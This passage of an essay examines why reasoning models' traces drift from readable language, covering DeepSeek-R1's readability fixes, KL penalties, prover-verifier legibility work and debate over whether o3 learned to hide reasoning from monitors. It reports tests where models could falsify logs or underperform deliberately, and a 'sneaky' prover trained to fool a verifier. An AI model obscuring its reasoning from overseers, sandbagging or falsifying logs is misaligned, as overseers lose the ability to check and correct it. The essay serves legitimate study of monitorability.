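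Shuffling would be a useful test for naturally occurring gibberish. It should hurt the model's performance if the text is a private language, but make little difference if the text provides only extra computation. The abstract tokens show only that a private language is possible. The developers prepared the model to use them before reinforcement learning began, so it didn't have to discover the language through a series of lucky rollouts.

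Language mixing remains the best evidence that a form of unreadable text can arise during training and help the model. Besides blocking switches between English and Chinese, Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether each possible switch would be useful, and used it to guide the model's writing. The guided responses consistently did better than responses in one language. This supports selection as an explanation for particular switches, but not for indiscriminate mixing.

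### DeepSeek-V3.2's shorthand

If compression drives the change in a model's language, the model's shorthand should save tokens. 1a3orn checked this in traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training included a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. The traces came from puzzles in which the model had to put events in order, each named after an animal.

The traces became terser as they went on. The model dropped verbs, left out spaces after commas and shortened the animals' names. The shorter names saved no tokens, although the text looked like the beginning of a compressed language. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, already treats common words as single units. Shortening "Dog" to "Dg" or "Fish" to "Fs" turns one token into two, and "Cat" and "Ct" are one token each.

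1a3orn then took a longer passage that used the abbreviations and restored the full words, leaving everything else unchanged. This shortened the passage from 92 tokens to 89. The abbreviations looked shorter to a person but had made the passage about 3% longer for the model, so a length penalty would have slightly discouraged them.

1a3orn thinks the model was imitating how people write when they work through a problem quickly. Occasional Chinese words in models' traces support this. In one example that another LessWrong user found, a model wrote the nonsensical 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The last characters are both pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily choose the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from people's hurried writing. There would be no reason for the mistake to appear in a code that training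 had optimised for reward.

This counts against the idea of a new, efficient language, at least in this model. It's weaker evidence against selection in general, because a form's origin doesn't explain why it became common. Leaving out verbs can save tokens even if "Dg" doesn't. A length penalty might therefore select for hurried notes because of their clipped sentences, and the wasteful abbreviations would spread with them by hitchhiking.

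The token counts also come from a single passage, of a kind that readers can mostly decode. Imitation of human notes explains o3's text much less convincingly, since people don't fill their notes with "disclaim disclaim" and "illusions".

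## What happens when training holds the text to ordinary language

Requiring a model to reason in ordinary language should lower its reward only if the unreadable text was helping to earn it. DeepSeek came closest to a public test of this when it built DeepSeek-R1, a more readable successor to R1-Zero.

### DeepSeek-R1's readable examples

DeepSeek suspects that R1-Zero mixed languages because its base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. For R1, the company first made a set of readable traces. It sampled several R1-Zero traces for each of thousands of problems, kept those with correct answers, and used simple rules to discard any that were repetitive or mixed languages. Its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote the remaining traces, translating the reasoning into the language of the question where necessary. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through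 reinforcement learning* (2025) adds that human annotators wrote conversational versions of some traces for the rewriting model to copy, and that people checked the results.

DeepSeek trained R1 to reason in ordinary language mainly for commercial reasons, because users prefer reasoning that sounds like a person thinking. As a result, R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek warns that it engineered this lively style and that the style doesn't show that the model has humanlike intelligence.

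DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model, rather than R1-Zero, on these examples. R1 inherited none of the changes to R1-Zero's weights, so it could pick up R1-Zero's habits only through the rewritten text. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct traces, leaving out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It then started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on these traces and about 200,000 other examples.

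*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Stage | AIME | CNMO | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| Base model fine-tuned on readable traces | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning with a language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Base model fine-tuned on the larger set | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
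| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 19-point drop on the AIME may not be due to readability, because the model in the second row had only imitated a few thousand examples, without any of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. The final model, R1, beat R1-Zero on the AIME and on coding but remained 9 points behind on CNMO and 4 behind on GPQA. Readable reasoning might explain those gaps, but so might the amount of training, since R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 on the same number of processors.

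The step from the third row to the fourth is more informative. DeepSeek discarded the weights and kept only correct traces that passed its filters, yet scores on these four tests did not fall. They should have fallen if the kinds of text it filtered out had been important for reaching correct answers. However, learning only from correct traces can raise accuracy by itself, which might hide a small loss. The language reward had also already made the traces more consistent.

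### The language-consistency reward

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

Ignoring the reward for tags, a correct rollout with 90% of its words in the target language gets 1.9, and a wrong one with 100% gets 1.0. Correctness therefore matters more than language when some rollouts are right and others wrong. When all of them are right, their rewards differ only by language, and GRPO magnifies even small differences, as it does with a length penalty. The language reward is therefore strongest on problems the model has already mastered, where it has the least effect on learning to solve them.

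To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without this reward for 5,000 steps. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward and gradually got worse without it. The published plot's scale runs only from 0.86 to 1.00, so even the model trained without the reward seems to have kept about six words in seven in the target language.

This model had already learned from R1's cleaned-up traces, so a readable start didn't prevent language mixing. The comparable maths scores fit neutral drift or hitchhiking, since removing the mixing didn't noticeably lower them. The slight loss in coding might mean that some of the mixing was useful. It could also be chance, which is hard to rule out when DeepSeek shows only one curve for each condition, or the new reward might have diverted some of the updates from improving correctness.

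A reward like this can't detect most of the strange text in other models. For example, a trace that repeated "disclaim" a thousand times would get the full score for English. DeepSeek also had to lower the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning because higher temperatures made the text incoherent. That agrees with the experiments in which very random sampling introduced gibberish.

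Language rewards can reduce accuracy more when a model reasons poorly in the target language. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason in the language of the question. When the researchers removed the language reward, accuracy improved and the model answered every question in English. That looks like selection, because English reasoning earned more reward. The English reasoning would still be readable to people who know English.

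A crude reward may not produce readable text either. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined the same training method, in which a language detector passes or fails each response. A stronger model also scored the reasoning. The traces often contained Chinese and English words, and the researchers concluded that the model added just enough of the target language to pass. In one trace, lines start in Thai and then switch to Chinese and fragments of formulas.

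### Earlier work on drifting language

Researchers had studied language drift for years before reasoning models existed. Sullivan and Koller describe work from 2018 in which simple agents, trained from scratch to achieve goals together, invented codes out of abstract symbols. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues trained language models to play referential games and found that the meanings of words shifted. In these games, a speaker describes something so that a listener can pick it out. If the speaker starts calling cats "dogs" and the listener learns to choose the cat, both still get the reward.

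A reasoning model is in a similar position, except that the same network both writes and reads the trace. A single update can change both how the network uses a word and how it interprets that word, whereas a separate listener would have to learn the new usage afterward.

One remedy was to tie words to things outside the conversation. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela trained two agents to translate from French to German through an English message. Rewarding fluent English helped preserve the grammar, but the results were best when the message also had to match a picture. "The dog is asleep" would score well on fluency even if the picture showed a cat. KL penalties and language rewards have much the same weakness, so they are better suited to preventing mixed languages than changes in what words mean.

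Another remedy was to alternate training for reward with further imitation of human examples. Seeded iterated learning, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses human text less directly. It starts with an agent that has learned from human language. A copy of the agent trains for reward and then produces examples, which the original agent imitates before the cycle repeats. The hope is that regular patterns survive imitation better than accidental ones. DeepSeek's procedure for R1 is similar, but adds filters and rewriting to remove the strange text explicitly.

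### KL penalties in practice

A KL penalty affects every choice of words, including those that a language reward ignores, but the penalties in recent training are often too weak to hold much in place. GRPO estimates the divergence from the probabilities that the reference copy and the model in training give to the same text:

$$\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi} - \ln\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi} - 1$$

For a single word, the slope of the penalty with respect to ln π is 1 − π_ref/π, which is always below 1. At DeepSeek's weight of 0.001, the penalty pushes down a word the model has come to overuse by less than 0.001 per use, while the rollout's advantage pushes the word up or down by about 1.

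The comparison is a little less lopsided than that, because random pushes partly cancel while the pull accumulates. Suppose a neutral word appears in half of R1-Zero's rollouts, and every group contains both right and wrong answers. Over 400 steps, the word appears about 102,000 times, so the pull adds up to at most 102. The random pushes typically add up to about 226 on the same scale (12,800 groups, each contributing a standard deviation of 2). DeepSeek then replaced the reference with the current model, which reset the pull to zero.

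DeepSeek did this because the model can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and the company wanted to balance exploration with stability. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025), a method for unusually long reinforcement learning runs, also resets the reference to a recent copy, because the penalty can otherwise dominate training and stop the model from improving. DAPO drops the penalty for a similar reason. The developers made these changes to let the model learn more, and their reasons had nothing to do with how the text reads.

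Developers also apply the penalty in different places. PPO, an older algorithm, usually subtracts it from the reward at every token, so a long response accumulates a larger penalty. DeepSeek notes that this can discourage long reasoning. GRPO instead puts the penalty directly into the training objective.

Clipping can unintentionally keep a model's text close to ordinary language, because the usual 20% limit favours common words over rare ones. R1 lacked most of this effect too, because DeepSeek used a clip ratio of 10 in its first reinforcement learning stage. A token's probability could rise elevenfold in one update before reaching the upper limit, and the lower limit had no effect. R1's readability is therefore more plausibly due to readable examples and the language reward than to its KL penalty or clipping.

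### The price of solutions that others can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured a different kind of readability in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They found that training only for correct answers on school maths problems could make the written solutions harder to check.

Their remedy used a small model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, was trained in two roles. In its "helpful" role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it, which gave the verifier practice at spotting deception. The training used only the verifier as a reader, but over several rounds, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

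The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone. The researchers call this gap a "legibility tax." Schoen cites this work as a reason to doubt that training can keep reasoning readable without making the model less accurate.

It supports that doubt only in part. A solution can be hard to check because it skips steps, even if every word is ordinary English. The prover also had to satisfy a weak reader, which is a much stricter demand than avoiding gibberish. The tax therefore reflects the difficulty of explaining things to someone else more than the value of a private vocabulary.

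### When safety training made o3 worse

OpenAI's o3 went through a further stage of training that, on the face of it, should have kept its reasoning close to ordinary language. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes this stage, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason explicitly through safety rules before answering. It includes supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and so grades the reasoning token by token.

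Yet Schoen, who had originally blamed capability training for o3's loops of repeated words, concluded from a comparison of checkpoints that the loops grew mainly during this stage. The odd vocabulary appeared before that stage began. In a trace that Schoen and Nitishinskaya shared from an earlier checkpoint, the model writes "But overshadow parted illusions" and then moves straight to a fairly clear argument about how it would be expected to score.

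Fine-tuning pulls a model towards its examples, whatever they look like, so training meant to keep the text in ordinary language could instead reinforce odd words. Deliberative alignment doesn't require people to write the example traces. If they came from a model that already wrote "overshadow" and "illusions", fine-tuning would have rewarded those words wherever they appeared. DeepSeek, by contrast, had its examples rewritten and checked before training on them.

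Another possible explanation is conflicting habits, one of the causes in 1a3orn's typology: the model had learned one way of reasoning from capability training and was now learning another. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by checking the examples for loops. Imitation would be the obvious cause if there were any, and interference between the two habits would be more likely if there were none. Schoen's comparison comes from one model and doesn't show that fine-tuning always has this effect.

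*OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a more worrying cause. Its author suspects that OpenAI trained against the content of o3's traces and that the model learned to hide its reasoning from "the watchers". The author also points out that OpenAI has never explained the strange text. But "watchers" and the other odd terms were spreading before any safety training began, so they can't have come from pressure during safety training. Earlier pressure on the traces remains possible.

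A commenter on the same post argues that "obfuscated" is the wrong word. In one comparison, a second model could monitor o3 about as well as o4-mini and Kimi K2. At maximum reasoning effort, o3 was easier to monitor than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces are much cleaner. A trace can therefore be messy and still contain the information a monitor needs.

Between the end of the capability training that OpenAI studied and o3's release, the share of traces that discussed grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test where the model could falsify logs, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the log test had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it. Training that holds traces to ordinary language could leave the same doubt.

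### Is unreadable reasoning the default?

Schoen argues that outcome-only reinforcement learning will change the meanings of words enough to make traces harder to monitor, unless developers act to prevent it. Schoen doesn't expect loops or an entirely new language, and thinks low-effort countermeasures would probably work. The evidence includes o3 before its safety training, the poor readability of R1-Zero, and the gibberish that spread in Meta's coding model.

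On this view, a model with clear traces was probably trained with some kind of pressure on them. Schoen applies this to the Claude models, whose traces read like ordinary helpful English, and to the later OpenAI models whose traces have become more like that.

nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think that reward leaves the style of reasoning largely open, so the result depends on the starting point and on details of the training. They regard o3 as the outlier. nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families, some of them more capable than o3 and probably trained with more reinforcement learning, and found nothing nearly as strange. If o3's style were the default, some other developer should have arrived at it with a simple recipe. R1-Zero had a simple recipe, and nostalgebraist remembers its traces as much easier to read than o3's.

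1a3orn adds that developers often train a new model on traces from the previous one before its reinforcement learning begins, so strange habits can pass from one model to the next. 1a3orn guesses that the GPT-5 models learned from o3 in this way. If so, their odd vocabulary adds little evidence beyond o3's.

#### What Anthropic has said

Supporters of drift and of selection both cite the Claude models as evidence. According to nostalgebraist's summary, Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded or penalised traces during reinforcement learning until it stopped with the Claude 4.5 models. Those models still learned from the traces of earlier Claude models before their own reinforcement learning. Anthropic also accidentally passed traces to the grader in some training episodes for several recent models, though it did not instruct the grader to score them.

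According to nostalgebraist, this is evidence that a good start matters, because the newer models stayed readable after the deliberate pressure ended. Schoen replies that every Claude model has had substantial training on its traces. Earlier models passed on the effects of that pressure to later ones, and training the final answers can also affect the style of the reasoning.

Much of this disagreement is about what to call the same history. A readable start that comes from an earlier model's supervised traces is both a good start and a form of pressure. The factual question is whether that readability lasts through a long training run in which nothing else maintains it. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model is slight evidence that it may not, at least for language mixing, though most of the model's words stayed in the right language. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that outcome-only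 training can also make traces more informative in its early stages. The effect depended heavily on the training data, particularly its diversity and whether it included instruction-following tasks, and didn't track improvements in reasoning. This makes it harder to say that outcome-only training has a single default effect on traces.

#### Anchors that nobody can see

nostalgebraist's main complaint is about how Schoen uses evidence. If a model writes unreadable traces, that counts in favour of the default. If it writes readable ones, its developer must have used countermeasures, or might have. Since most developers don't disclose enough to rule this out, it is hard to name a finished model that would count against Schoen's view. nostalgebraist notes that R1 has served both purposes, first as an example of illegible reasoning and then, when its traces turned out to be readable, as an example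 of successful countermeasures.

Schoen has a reasonable answer in the case of R1. DeepSeek described R1-Zero's problems and what it did to fix them, so there is no need to assume a hidden anchor. nostalgebraist points out that Jose's illegibility scores for R1-Zero and R1 were close, at 4.59 and 4.30, which would mean that the fixes achieved little, but R1's score came from the host that seems to have been faulty, so the comparison is very weak evidence. R1-Zero's weights are public, and scoring both models through a reliable host would be an easy way to get a better comparison.

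I think the complaint is right for most other models. It also applies to the opposing view, since anyone can blame a model's unreadable reasoning on a bad start or a bug without knowing how its developer trained it.

Developers could resolve much of this by publishing a few details about each stage of training. They would need to say where the fine-tuning traces came from and how they were filtered, whether any grader saw the reasoning and in what share of episodes, and what KL penalty, language reward and length penalty they used. Scoring readability on the same problems at several checkpoints would show when the text changed. If Schoen is right, a model that starts out readable and faces no later pressure on its wording should become steadily harder to follow. If nostalgebraist and 1a3orn are right, many such models should stay readable, and the exceptions should have something unusual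 in their starting point or training setup.

Even then, no model would start from purely human language. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding machine-written text, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.
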